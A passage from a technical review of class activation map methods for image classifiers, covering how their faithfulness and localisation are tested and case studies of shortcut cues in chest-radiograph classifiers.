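The proportion of such photographs depends on how carefully annotators look. Estimates from three earlier re-annotations that allowed several labels per photograph range from 14.9% to 21.6%. Even the lowest estimate amounts to more than 7,000 photographs. Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators for every visible object, then limited the task to objects that stand out at first sight because people disagreed about tiny items in the background.

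Wrong labels may distort localisation scores less than the 12% suggests. One photograph's original label named the wrong species of snake, but the map for that species would probably still highlight the snake and pass the box test. If the labelled object isn't in the photograph, however, no box can be correct.

Photographs with several classes are a bigger problem for comparing methods. The centred blob and the few-box network produce the same map whatever the class, so they succeed only if the labelled object happens to be the one they mark. A class activation map for "computer mouse" could still pick out the mouse. Averaging over all photographs hides this difference, because most of them show only one class. The difference can't show up on the OpenImages benchmark either, because Choe and colleagues removed photographs with several labels when they built it.

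The largest object in a photograph is not always the easiest one for a network to recognise. Volkov and colleagues cropped each photograph to its individual objects and classified the crops. In about 10% of cases, the networks misclassified the largest object but classified a smaller one correctly. Zhou and colleagues' rule of keeping only the largest highlighted region could therefore discard the object that the network had recognised.

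The boxes from Volkov and colleagues allow a stricter test of localisation maps than the usual one, although their study did not test such maps. Researchers could draw separate maps for the mouse and the keyboard in the same photograph and check each against its own box. If the two boxes do not overlap, a method that gives the same box for both classes can exceed an IoU of 0.5 for at most one of them.

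## Whether the map shows what the classifier used

A map can pass the box test and still mislead a viewer about what the classifier used, as with the baseball bats that Oquab and colleagues' network recognised from the field. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives the example of a photograph of a car on a road. One classifier might recognise the car, while another might have learned that photographs of roads are usually labelled "car". The map for either classifier could highlight the car or the road.

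| The classifier relied on | The map highlights | Box test | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Car | Pass | Yes |
| Car | Road | Fail | No |
| Road | Car | Pass | No |
| Road | Road | Fail | Yes |

A map that highlights the car gets the same box score whether the classifier relied on the car or on the road. If the classifier relied on the road, it may miss a car parked in a field, and a map that highlights the car hides that risk. A map that highlights the road correctly shows that the classifier used a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label without being part of the labelled object. Eshghi and colleagues point out that a faithful map can reveal an unwanted shortcut. Box accuracy would measure faithfulness only if we already knew that the classifier relied on the object.

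To find out what the classifier relied on, researchers have to change the network or the photograph and see what happens. This is necessary even for networks with global average pooling and one linear layer, because their class maps account exactly for the class score only on the feature grid. In other networks, Grad-CAM can be wrong even on the grid.

### Randomising the network's weights

If a map explains a particular network, it should change when the network's weights change. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this by replacing trained weights with random ones. The researchers randomised an Inception v3 network trained on ImageNet in 17 steps, starting with the layer that produces the class scores and working down to the first layers. After each step, they compared the new maps with the originals. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and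 kept the trained weights in the others.

Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from Grad-CAM and the plain gradient. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU on the way back to the pixels, produced almost the same picture even when every weight was random. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map to add fine detail. Both pictures closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained network.

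Some results were hard to judge by eye. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several steps, although the pattern of positive and negative values stopped resembling the original almost immediately.

Grad-CAM passed because its weights come from the layers above the feature maps, so randomising those layers changes how Grad-CAM combines the feature maps. In the four-position example, if randomisation happened to give "dog" the weights that "cat" had before, the peak would move from the muzzle to the fur. Once randomisation reaches the lower layers, the feature maps change too.

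Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training images. Grad-CAM maps from these networks differed from those of normally trained ones and were more fragmented.

However, the result depends on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used four measures on Inception v3. On one, structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps stayed about as close to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth and coarse, which may make them score as similar even when their peaks move.

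Passing the test does not show that a map is correct. A method that used the network's weights to seed a random pattern would pass. More realistically, Grad-CAM returned (3, 1) for the two-position network described earlier, when the true contributions were −3 and 3. That map would change if the weights did, but it highlights the position that lowered the score. Adebayo and colleagues therefore present their test as a way to reject methods that are unsuitable for a task.

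A failed test can also be misleading. If a photograph contains a single object on a plain background, maps from a trained and a random network may both fall on the object because nothing else produces a response. This can happen, since the summed feature maps of Cao and Wu's untrained networks often located objects. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore repeated the test on images that combined several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because its maps focused on the relevant object for the trained network but not for the random one. The test result thus depends on the images as well as the method.

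### A network with no access to part of the image

For most networks, nobody knows what the correct map is. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network for which part of the correct map is known. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, which left feature maps measuring 14 × 14. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all the weights from the lower nine rows of these feature maps at zero throughout training. The remaining connections did not reach the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, so this 24% of the image could not affect the output.

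The network still classified well, probably because most subjects are near the centre. Its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was 87.0%, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the restriction.

For the test, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 images, each showing two animals of the same kind, one in the usable part and one in the unusable strip. For each image in the first set, they joined the top 170 pixel rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another. They created the second set with an image generator. They then measured how strongly each map highlighted the strip, using the ratio

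$$\mu = \frac{\text{root of the summed squares in the strip}}{\text{root of the summed squares in the whole map}}$$

The table gives the average of this ratio multiplied by 100. The variants Ablation-CAM, XGrad-CAM and Opti-CAM calculate the weight of each feature map in other ways. Eigen-CAM uses the main pattern of variation in the feature maps and ignores the class.

| Method | Assembled photographs | Generated images |
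|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| Uniform map, for comparison | 49.1 | 49.1 |

A ratio of 0.227 means the strip contains about 5% of the map's summed squares, not 22.7% of the highlighted area. Grad-CAM therefore usually placed most of its emphasis on the part of the image the network could use. But any emphasis on the strip is an error, and a viewer could easily conclude from it that the second animal contributed to the prediction.

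The error arises because all these methods except HiResCAM apply a single weight to an entire feature map, as Grad-CAM did in the two-position network. A response to the lower animal therefore gets the same weight as a response to the upper one, even though the gradient for the lower one is zero. The lower animal produces a response because the network applies the same filters everywhere, even where later layers discard the result. Score-CAM does not use gradients, but it produces the same error because it also uses one weight per feature map.

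Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a result for a simple network with random weights. It has one convolutional layer, followed by max pooling and a linear layer that ignores the lower half of the grid. With $V > 20$ filters, the expected Grad-CAM value at every position is at least

$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m \rVert_2$$

Here $m$ is the image patch beneath the position, $\tau$ is the spread of the random weights, and $h \times w$ and $h' \times w'$ are the grid sizes before and after pooling. The bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the half that the network ignores.

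This is expected with random weights, because the sum for a position is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM's ReLU replaces negative sums with zero, so the average has to be positive wherever there is a response. The experiment is stronger evidence because it used a trained network, but it is still an extreme case, since ordinary networks have no region with all its connections cut. In a network with global average pooling, every grid position has the same weight, so this error cannot occur.

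### From grid cells to pixels

Despite its perfect score, HiResCAM makes a different error when its map is enlarged to the size of the image. The original map is zero in the lower nine rows of the grid, which is correct because those rows contribute nothing. The enlarged map is blank from pixel row 89 to the bottom, or 61% of the image, but only the last 54 pixel rows, or 24%, have no influence on the prediction. The other 82 blank rows can affect it.

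Large receptive fields cause this mismatch. The lowest grid row that the network still uses lies over pixel rows 65 to 80. Its cells can respond to pixels as far down as row 170, about 90 rows below the area they colour in the enlarged map. An animal's leg at row 120 could therefore raise the class score, but the map would show its contribution higher up.

The units in Zhou and colleagues' scene network depended mainly on a small part of their receptive fields, so the peak of an enlarged map is often near the evidence the classifier used. But the peak may not mark the exact location of that evidence, and the classifier may also have used information from areas that are blank on the map.

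Ahmed and Syfullah (2026), in *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, used Grad-CAM to check that a small network relied on the signer's hand. They note that each cell of their 14 × 14 grid corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, which is too coarse to separate fingers. The problem is larger than the patch size suggests, because their network also contains channel attention, which averages each feature map over the whole image and uses the averages to strengthen or weaken entire feature maps. A pixel anywhere in the photograph can therefore change every cell, not only the one that colours its patch.

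### Deletion and insertion

Since the grid cannot settle which pixels mattered, Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that change the pixels themselves. Deletion replaces the pixels in order of their importance in the map and records the probability of the class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly. Insertion starts from a blank or heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so the probability should rise quickly. The result of each test is the area under the curve:

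$$\text{area} = \int_0^1 P_c(q)\, dq$$

where $P_c(q)$ is the probability after replacing or restoring a fraction $q$ of the pixels. Both areas lie between 0 and 1. Low values are better for deletion and high values for insertion. Some studies stop early, after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels, according to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), and their scores are then not comparable with the rest.

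The four-position example illustrates the calculation, assuming that each quarter of the photograph affects only its own cell and that covering a quarter sets its responses to zero. In the dog map, the muzzle ranks first, followed by the two fur quarters and then the empty corner. The table gives the probability of "dog" after each step and the area under the straight lines joining these points. The random rows are averages over all possible orders.

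| Test and order | Start | 1 quarter | 2 quarters | 3 quarters | All 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map order | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Deletion, random order | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Insertion, map order | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Insertion, random order | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

The map does better than random order on both tests. But removing fur raises the probability of "dog" from 0.38 to 0.44, because fur favours "cat" in this classifier. If we instead rank the quarters by the difference between the dog and cat maps, the empty corner comes before the fur, and the scores improve to 0.45 for deletion and 0.76 for insertion. The ordinary dog map accounts exactly for the dog score, but it doesn't get the best result because the tests measure probability, which depends on the scores of all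 the classes.

The tests also use only how the pixels rank by value. A map with values 4, 1, 1 and 0 gets the same result as one with 4, 3, 3 and 0, although a viewer would draw different conclusions about how important the fur was.

### Why a high insertion score can mean little

Two studies from 2026 show why an insertion score should be compared with the score for random order. Ahmed and Syfullah tested 200 photographs of hand signs, starting each test from a blurred image. Grad-CAM scored 0.888, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.774 and random order scored 0.605. *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026) applied the same procedure to 200 photographs of diseased and healthy crops. Both methods scored higher than they had on the hand signs, with 0.932 for Grad-CAM and 0.925 for Grad-CAM++, but random order scored 0.902, so their advantage over it was much smaller.

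On the signs, Grad-CAM's score was 72% of the way from the random-order score to a perfect score of 1, while on the crops the better method's score was about 31% of the way. The crop score is higher, but it is weaker evidence that the map identified the important pixels.

Revealing pixels in random order probably did so well on the crops because the leaf fills most of the frame, so almost any selection of pixels shows some of it. The classifier may also have been able to classify many images correctly from the blurred starting image alone. In a separate test, it was still right for more than 90% of photographs at the fourth of five levels of blur.

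Scores vary just as much in other papers. In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021), random order scored 0.115 to 0.233 on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Petsiuk and colleagues' own method, also called RISE, scored 0.439 to 0.546 on the same photographs, far below what random order scored on the crops. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports an insertion score for RISE of 0.978 on handwritten digits and 0.50 on ImageNet.

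The two 2026 studies also differ in their deletion results. On the signs, Grad-CAM scored 0.081 and random order 0.211, so removing the highlighted pixels lowered the probability much faster than removing pixels at random. On the crops, the two methods scored 0.356 and 0.340, worse than the 0.225 for random order. Mandal and colleagues explain that removing a compact region can leave most of the leaf's texture in place. They consider insertion the more informative test for such photographs.

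Their explanation is plausible, but the comparison may also have favored the random control. Removing scattered pixels adds noise to the whole image, which may have lowered the probability whether or not those pixels were important. Noise alone reduced this classifier's accuracy from 99.57% to 20.16% at the strongest level tested.

The random scores also suggest that the two tests used different replacement values. A random deletion sequence read backwards is a random insertion sequence, so if both tests use the same replacement, their random areas should agree on average, as they do in the worked example. On the crops they were 0.225 and 0.902. Mandal and colleagues mention only a blurred baseline, but deletion almost certainly used something else, such as a constant colour. Petsiuk and colleagues recommended blurring for insertion and a constant colour for deletion. They found that a blurred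 canvas raised the insertion scores of all methods, and that blurring small regions did not delete them well because a good classifier could fill in the missing detail.

Grad-CAM also passed a version of the randomisation test on both networks, as its maps became almost uniform after the researchers randomised the final stage and the classification layer. For the crops, this shows that the maps depended on trained weights, but the deletion result does not establish whether the classifier depended on the highlighted pixels.

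A better control would have the same texture as a real map. Bae (2026), in *MinhwaNet*, compared maps of symbolic objects in Korean folk paintings with random order, shuffled maps, the class gradient, and the overall size of each patch's features, which does not depend on the class. The maps did better than all of these controls, but the test used a simplified classifier that worked only from image patches. The main classifier also used written descriptions of the paintings, so its predictions may have had other causes.

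### Replacement values, granularity and choice of class

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the replacement value matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. On 116 test scans, they removed patches in the order given by each of seven explanation methods, and did so in four ways. Two filled the patches with "black" or "white" values far outside the range of the scans, and a third, "minimum", used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, stopped the network's attention layers from using the removed patches, so no replacement was needed.

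The table shows the deletion areas for random order and three of the methods. Gradient Attention Rollout combines attention weights from all the layers with gradients of the class score.

| Order of patches | Black | Minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
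| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Grad-CAM was barely better than random order and HiResCAM was slightly worse with black patches, but both were clearly better with attention masking. Poolpol and colleagues suggest that the black patches disturbed the network so much that their position hardly mattered. The two best methods also changed order depending on the replacement, although their confidence intervals overlapped throughout.

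HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in every column. This does not contradict HiResCAM's guarantee, which holds only when a single linear layer follows the feature maps. The study covers only one classifier, with an accuracy of 57%, so it is weak evidence about how the methods compare in general.

The choice of class also had a large effect. Some attention-based methods produce the same map for every class, so Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes to make the comparison fairer. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336, which tied for best, to 0.475, the worst of any method apart from random order. HiResCAM's barely changed, from 0.417 to 0.421. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore seems to come from separating the classes. But the averaged versions also used the absolute values of the gradients instead of a ReLU, and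 the study did not test the two changes separately. Researchers must also choose whether to track the probability of the predicted class or of the correct one, which differ when the classifier is wrong.

Poolpol and colleagues name granularity, the size of the pieces removed, as another sensitive choice but did not vary it. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid on which its own method computes a map, which is a related setting. Coarser grids improved insertion scores on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and sharper maps improved deletion scores. Insertion begins with a black canvas, so a spread-out map helps by restoring secondary evidence from all over the image early on. The paper favors deletion because the images in the first steps of that test stay close to a real photograph.

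A related measure favours broad maps even more directly. It multiplies the photograph by the map and records how much confidence the classifier loses. A map with the value 1 everywhere would leave the photograph unchanged, so the classifier would lose no confidence. On the hand signs, the average loss was 53.7% for Grad-CAM and 97.4% for the more compact Grad-CAM++. Ahmed and Syfullah concluded that the network used the whole hand and that Grad-CAM was more faithful, but the measure's bias towards broad maps could also explain the difference.

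Given so many choices, the tests themselves need checking. According to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023), Tomsett and colleagues checked them and concluded that measures of faithfulness are unreliable.

### Retraining and more realistic replacements

Deletion results are ambiguous. When a grey patch covers a dog's head and the probability of "dog" falls, the network may have lost its evidence, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar image. The patch can also introduce new evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region on a plain canvas might look like a balloon.

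ROAR, a test by Hooker and colleagues, removes the pixels that a map ranks highest from every training and test image, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Retraining ensures that the network is tested on the same kind of altered images it was trained on. If the map is useful, removing these pixels should reduce accuracy more than removing random ones. Poolpol and colleagues report that several methods performed close to random on this test.

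But the retrained network is no longer the one the map explains. Suppose the original classifier relied on the road to recognise cars, and a faithful map highlights the road. With the roads removed, the new network can learn to recognise the cars themselves, and its accuracy may hardly fall. The faithful map would then score poorly on ROAR. ROAR measures whether the highlighted pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks, not whether the original network used them. It also requires training a new network for each method at each amount of removal.

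A second problem is that the shape of the removed region can reveal the class. If a map follows the outline of a bird, the hole is shaped like a bird, and a retrained network can learn to recognise that shape.

ROAD, short for "remove and debias", uses the original network without retraining it. It fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, so the hole blends into its surroundings. This reduces the unfamiliarity of the image and the visibility of the hole's outline.

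Inpainting still has to fill the gap with something. In the dog photograph, the area around the muzzle is partly fur, so the filling may look like more fur, which this classifier treats as evidence for "cat". The probability of "dog" would then fall both because the muzzle was removed and because fur was added, and the curve would not separate the two effects. Attention masking avoids this problem in a transformer, but an ordinary convolutional layer needs a value at every position.

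## What the maps have shown doctors and other users

Most people who use class activation maps look at some maps and judge whether the classifier relied on a sensible part of the image, without running deletion tests. In several well-known cases, this led researchers to a spurious cue, but they then had to confirm by other means that the classifier relied on it.

### Doctors, nurses and gender

Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 network to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. It did well on other photographs from the same search, but was only 82% accurate on a test set with the same balance of men and women in both jobs. The Grad-CAM maps were strongest on people's faces and hair, so the researchers suspected that the network was judging by gender.

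The network's mistakes fitted this explanation. It called several female doctors nurses and several male nurses doctors. The training photographs fitted it too, since 78% of those for "doctor" showed men and 93% of those for "nurse" showed women. Selvaraju and colleagues then added photographs of female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number per class the same. After retraining, accuracy on the balanced test set rose to 90%.

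The maps suggested the idea, but the evidence for it was the pattern of errors and the retraining. A map that peaks on a face can't show which property of the face the network used, and it would look the same if the network had judged by age.

### Metal tokens and hospitals

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest radiographs from three American hospital systems. The labels recorded pneumonia in 34.2% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network trained on both sets could therefore improve its predictions just by recognising the hospital.

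They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random radiograph with pneumonia than to a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new radiographs from the two combined, but only 0.805 on those from Mount Sinai alone, 0.733 on those from the NIH alone and 0.815 on those from Indiana, the third system. Ranking the combined radiographs only by which hospital they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

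Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital each radiograph came from, so they could find out what in the image might reveal it. This network was right for more than 99.9% of the radiographs from Mount Sinai and the NIH. In some examples, its class activation maps peaked on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side.

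The published examples make the evidence look more concentrated than it was, because Zech and colleagues subtracted the maps for the other two hospitals, and then the average of the result, to make the strongest cells stand out. On average, 36 of the 49 cells in the 7 × 7 grid were each enough to identify the NIH with at least 95% certainty, so covering the token would probably not have stopped the network from recognising the hospital.

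The maps in this case came from the network that identified the hospital, so they don't show what the pneumonia network used. But people often describe the case as one of a model predicting pneumonia from metal tokens, as Draelos and Carin do.

The evidence about the pneumonia network comes from a separate experiment, in which Zech and colleagues assembled five training cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every cohort, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

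| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on images from those two hospitals. Its results on Indiana were lower in all four unbalanced cohorts, but these figures are imprecise because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital's identity, but it does not show that the network identified the hospital by the token.

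Zech and colleagues found another cue without using maps. A network could tell images from Mount Sinai's emergency department apart from those from its wards with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was less common in the emergency department (32.8% against 41.1%). When the researchers looked through the images, they found that the emergency department used scanners from a different manufacturer, whose files had inverted colours. A heat map is poorly suited to showing a cue like this because the cue is present everywhere in the picture.

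### COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest radiographs. They often took positive examples from one source and negative examples from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites and negative ones from the NIH. The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its predictive performance on radiographs from Spain.

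They made their maps with Expected Gradients, not class activation mapping. Expected Gradients extends integrated gradients by averaging over many reference images, and it gives a value for every pixel. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers, arrows drawn on the images, the image edges and the diaphragm.

DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph, and compared the effect with that of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the new marker raised the log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. The reported p-value implies that only four of the 1,000 random swaps raised the odds more. In the positive image, the log odds fell by 5.63, and no random swap lowered them as much.

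In positive images, the maps had also highlighted the shoulders, which tended to appear at the top edge of the picture. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the shoulders of a negative image up to the top corners, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about 700-fold. Again, four of 1,000 random patches had a larger effect.

These edits are stronger evidence than the maps because they test a specific cue against random changes of the same size. They are also easier to interpret than blanking out pixels, since the replacement is a real part of a radiograph. But the reported effects come from individual images, so they don't show how much of the network's overall accuracy depended on each cue.

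DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing at a new hospital may not expose a shortcut. Patient positioning differed between positive and negative images in both of their datasets, so a network that relied on positioning could still do fairly well on the external dataset.

*Towards Trustworthy Healthcare AI* (2022) applied Ablation-CAM to more than 100 radiographs from another COVID-19 dataset. The maps for a ResNet-50 often highlighted shoulders and arms and sometimes missed the lungs entirely, while those for a Swin transformer highlighted the lungs. This resembles what DeGrave and colleagues found, but no one edited the shoulders to see whether the ResNet's prediction changed. Ablation-CAM adds further doubt because it weights each feature map by how much the class score falls when that map is removed. In a ResNet, this weight is proportional to $w_k^c F_k$ instead of $w_k^c$, so the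 result is not the exact breakdown that CAM provides.

### How well the maps locate disease

A doctor may also want a map to show where the disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues tested how well maps do this in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022), using a collection of X-rays called CheXlocalize. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference. Three others outlined the same images independently, so that the maps could be compared with human performance.

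Grad-CAM generally located the findings better than the other methods, but Ridley reported in *Solving the 'black box'* that all seven methods did worse than the radiologists on the ten findings tested. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the radiologists on small findings and those with complex shapes, as expected for a map with so few cells. Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the classifier was more confident, so the maps are least accurate for the uncertain predictions that a doctor would have the most reason to check.

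Even a high overlap score would not show that a map had located the disease. Many findings tend to occur in the same part of the chest, so a box placed there without looking at the image will often overlap the finding.

### Keeping the box and changing its position

Shixin Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of the score comes from position alone. The idea is similar to the centred blob that Choe and colleagues used on photographs. Qiu took the box predicted from each map and changed only its position to make three controls: a shifted box, a randomly placed box and a box at the centre of the image. For each finding, the map had to score higher than the best control.

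The main test used ChestX-ray14, an NIH collection whose labels were extracted by software from written reports. Radiologists drew 984 boxes on 880 of its images, covering eight findings. Qiu trained three networks (DenseNet-121, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny) on the labels alone, three times each. A box counted as correct if its IoU was at least 0.1, a much looser standard than on ImageNet.

A second measure counts a predicted box as correct if at least a tenth of it overlaps the finding. On this measure, a repositioned box was correct every time for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so results for cardiomegaly can't show whether a map located anything. Qiu therefore counted successes on the other seven findings.

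CAM and Grad-CAM each beat the controls on two to four of those seven, depending on the network and the measure. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121 at an IoU of 0.1. PACE, Qiu's own method, combines CAM with a map of unusual areas.

| | CAM | Grad-CAM | PACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct boxes, averaged over eight findings | 48.4% | 53.3% | 59.8% |
| Correct boxes for the best control | 37.1% | 36.3% | 32.5% |
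| Findings on which the map beat the control | 2 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Median area of predicted box relative to true box | 5.9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

The controls scored about three quarters as high as CAM. A finding counted as a success only if CAM's advantage was statistically significant in all three training runs after correction for multiple tests. Each finding had only 79 to 180 boxes, and Qiu's simulations showed that the test was very strict. CAM scored below the control or level with it on only two findings, nodules and pneumonia. On the other three, it scored higher but not reliably enough to count.

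Qiu repeated the test on CheXlocalize, with 2,744 boxes on 584 images. CAM beat the controls on two or three of eight findings, depending on the measure. On the measure based on the predicted box's area, Grad-CAM averaged 59.8%, slightly below its control's 60.6%.

Qiu gave the radiologists the same test, because these results would mean little if nobody could beat the controls. One group's outlines served as the prediction and the other group's as the truth. The radiologists beat the controls on four to seven of the seven or eight informative findings.

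The range is wide because the result depends on how the comparison is set up. When the three radiologists' outlines were treated as the prediction, the radiologists succeeded on seven of eight findings at an IoU of 0.1. When the roles were reversed, they succeeded on four, only one more than CAM. The comparison also left out findings that only one group had marked, which made the task easier for the radiologists. They did better than the maps in every version, though sometimes only slightly.

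### A map made without disease labels

Qiu also built a map from a network that had never seen a disease label. This network had learned from 520,000 radiographs by filling in hidden parts of the images. To map a new radiograph, Qiu compared each patch with the patch at the same position in 1,000 other radiographs, and recorded the distance to the closest match:

$$A(i) = \min_{r} \lVert f_i(x) - f_i(r) \rVert$$

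Here $f_i(x)$ is the network's representation of the patch at position $i$ in radiograph $x$, and $r$ runs over the 1,000 others. A high value means none of them looks similar to $x$ at that position.

Boxes from this map were correct for 50.4% of findings on average, compared with 48.4% for CAM. The difference was not statistically significant, but Qiu's tests did not establish that the two maps were equivalent either. The result also depended heavily on the network. One trained on 266,000 radiographs scored 32.3%, and one trained on ordinary photographs scored 14.1%, well below the score for a box fixed at the centre.

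A score around 50% on this benchmark is therefore not enough to show that a classifier learned from its labels where a disease appears. This is easy to overlook because 787 of the 880 images have only one box, so a map that marks anything unusual, without distinguishing between diseases, will often mark the right finding. Like ImageNet photographs of a single object, these images hardly test whether a map is specific to its class.

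Qiu found that the two methods often succeeded on different images, so their similar scores do not mean that CAM works by detecting unusual areas.

### How box size changes the result

A predicted box that is $\rho$ times as large as the true one cannot have an IoU above $1/\rho$, even if it contains the whole finding. CAM's typical box was 5.9 times as large as the true one, so its IoU could be at most 0.17, which is enough to pass at a threshold of 0.1 but not at 0.25.

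Qiu drew each box around the area where the map's values were above the midpoint between its lowest and highest values. This probably explains most of the difference between CAM and Grad-CAM, which on these three networks should differ only in Grad-CAM's ReLU. Negative values in a CAM map lower the midpoint, as in other maps rescaled by min-max normalisation, so more of the area is above it and the box is larger. Grad-CAM's ReLU sets negative values to zero before the midpoint is calculated.

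Qiu's figures support this explanation. At the original threshold, Grad-CAM was correct for 56.9% of the 984 boxes and CAM for 52.7%. With thresholds chosen to give boxes about 1.4 times the true size, Grad-CAM was correct for 57.8% and CAM for 58.6%. Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore seems to come from the rescaling.

Box size also affected the comparison with PACE. At the original threshold, PACE's boxes were correct 10.8 percentage points more often than CAM's, but with boxes of similar size the lead fell to 5.0 points. On CheXlocalize, PACE was 5.6 points behind CAM at the original threshold. With boxes of similar size it was 1.3 points ahead, but that difference was not significant.

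The position test has the same weakness. A large box still overlaps the finding after being moved, so its control is harder to beat. Qiu argues that methods can be compared by the number of findings on which they beat their controls, even when their boxes differ in size. But Qiu also says the radiologists' result changed from seven findings to four because of the size of their outlines. CAM might therefore beat its controls on more findings if a higher threshold made its boxes smaller.

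### A better locator that explains less

PACE multiplies the class activation map by the map of unusual areas, so a patch remains only if it scores high on both. This improved the boxes but made the map a less accurate guide to which areas affected the classifier's score. Qiu measured that accuracy by covering each cell of a 16 × 16 grid in turn, recording the change in the class score, and calculating how well these changes matched the map's ranking of the cells.

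On DenseNet-121, the correlation was 0.22 for CAM, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for PACE. PACE also came last on the other two networks and on CheXlocalize. This is expected because half of PACE's information comes from a network the classifier never used. Qiu recommends using the class activation map to learn why a classifier predicted a finding, and PACE only to find the region.

Even CAM's correlation is low, perhaps partly because its 7 × 7 grid is coarser than the grid of covered cells and because covering part of a radiograph produces an image unlike those the classifier was trained on. The test still gives little reason to trust the details of a map.

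PACE's advantage also depended on how the box was drawn. Qiu normally drew it around the largest connected area above the threshold. Drawing it around the area containing the map's highest point instead lowered PACE's accuracy from 63.6% to 42.0%, below both CAM and Grad-CAM, whose results changed by less than one point.

The study is a preprint by a single author, and its findings need independent replication. ChestX-ray14 has no separate boxes for tuning, so Qiu chose PACE's settings using the same 984 boxes he used to measure its success. When Qiu applied the finished method to CheXlocalize without changes, it beat Grad-CAM but lost to CAM. This problem affects the position test less, because that test used standard methods and a conventional threshold. But it covers only two collections of chest radiographs, and in ChestX-ray14 a single radiologist drew each box after being told which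 finding to look for.

### Do maps help people understand a classifier?

Selvaraju and colleagues tested whether maps help people choose the better of two networks. They showed 54 online workers maps from AlexNet and from the more accurate VGG-16 for photographs that both had classified correctly. The workers rated which network seemed more reliable on a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The average score was 1.00 with Guided Backpropagation and 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

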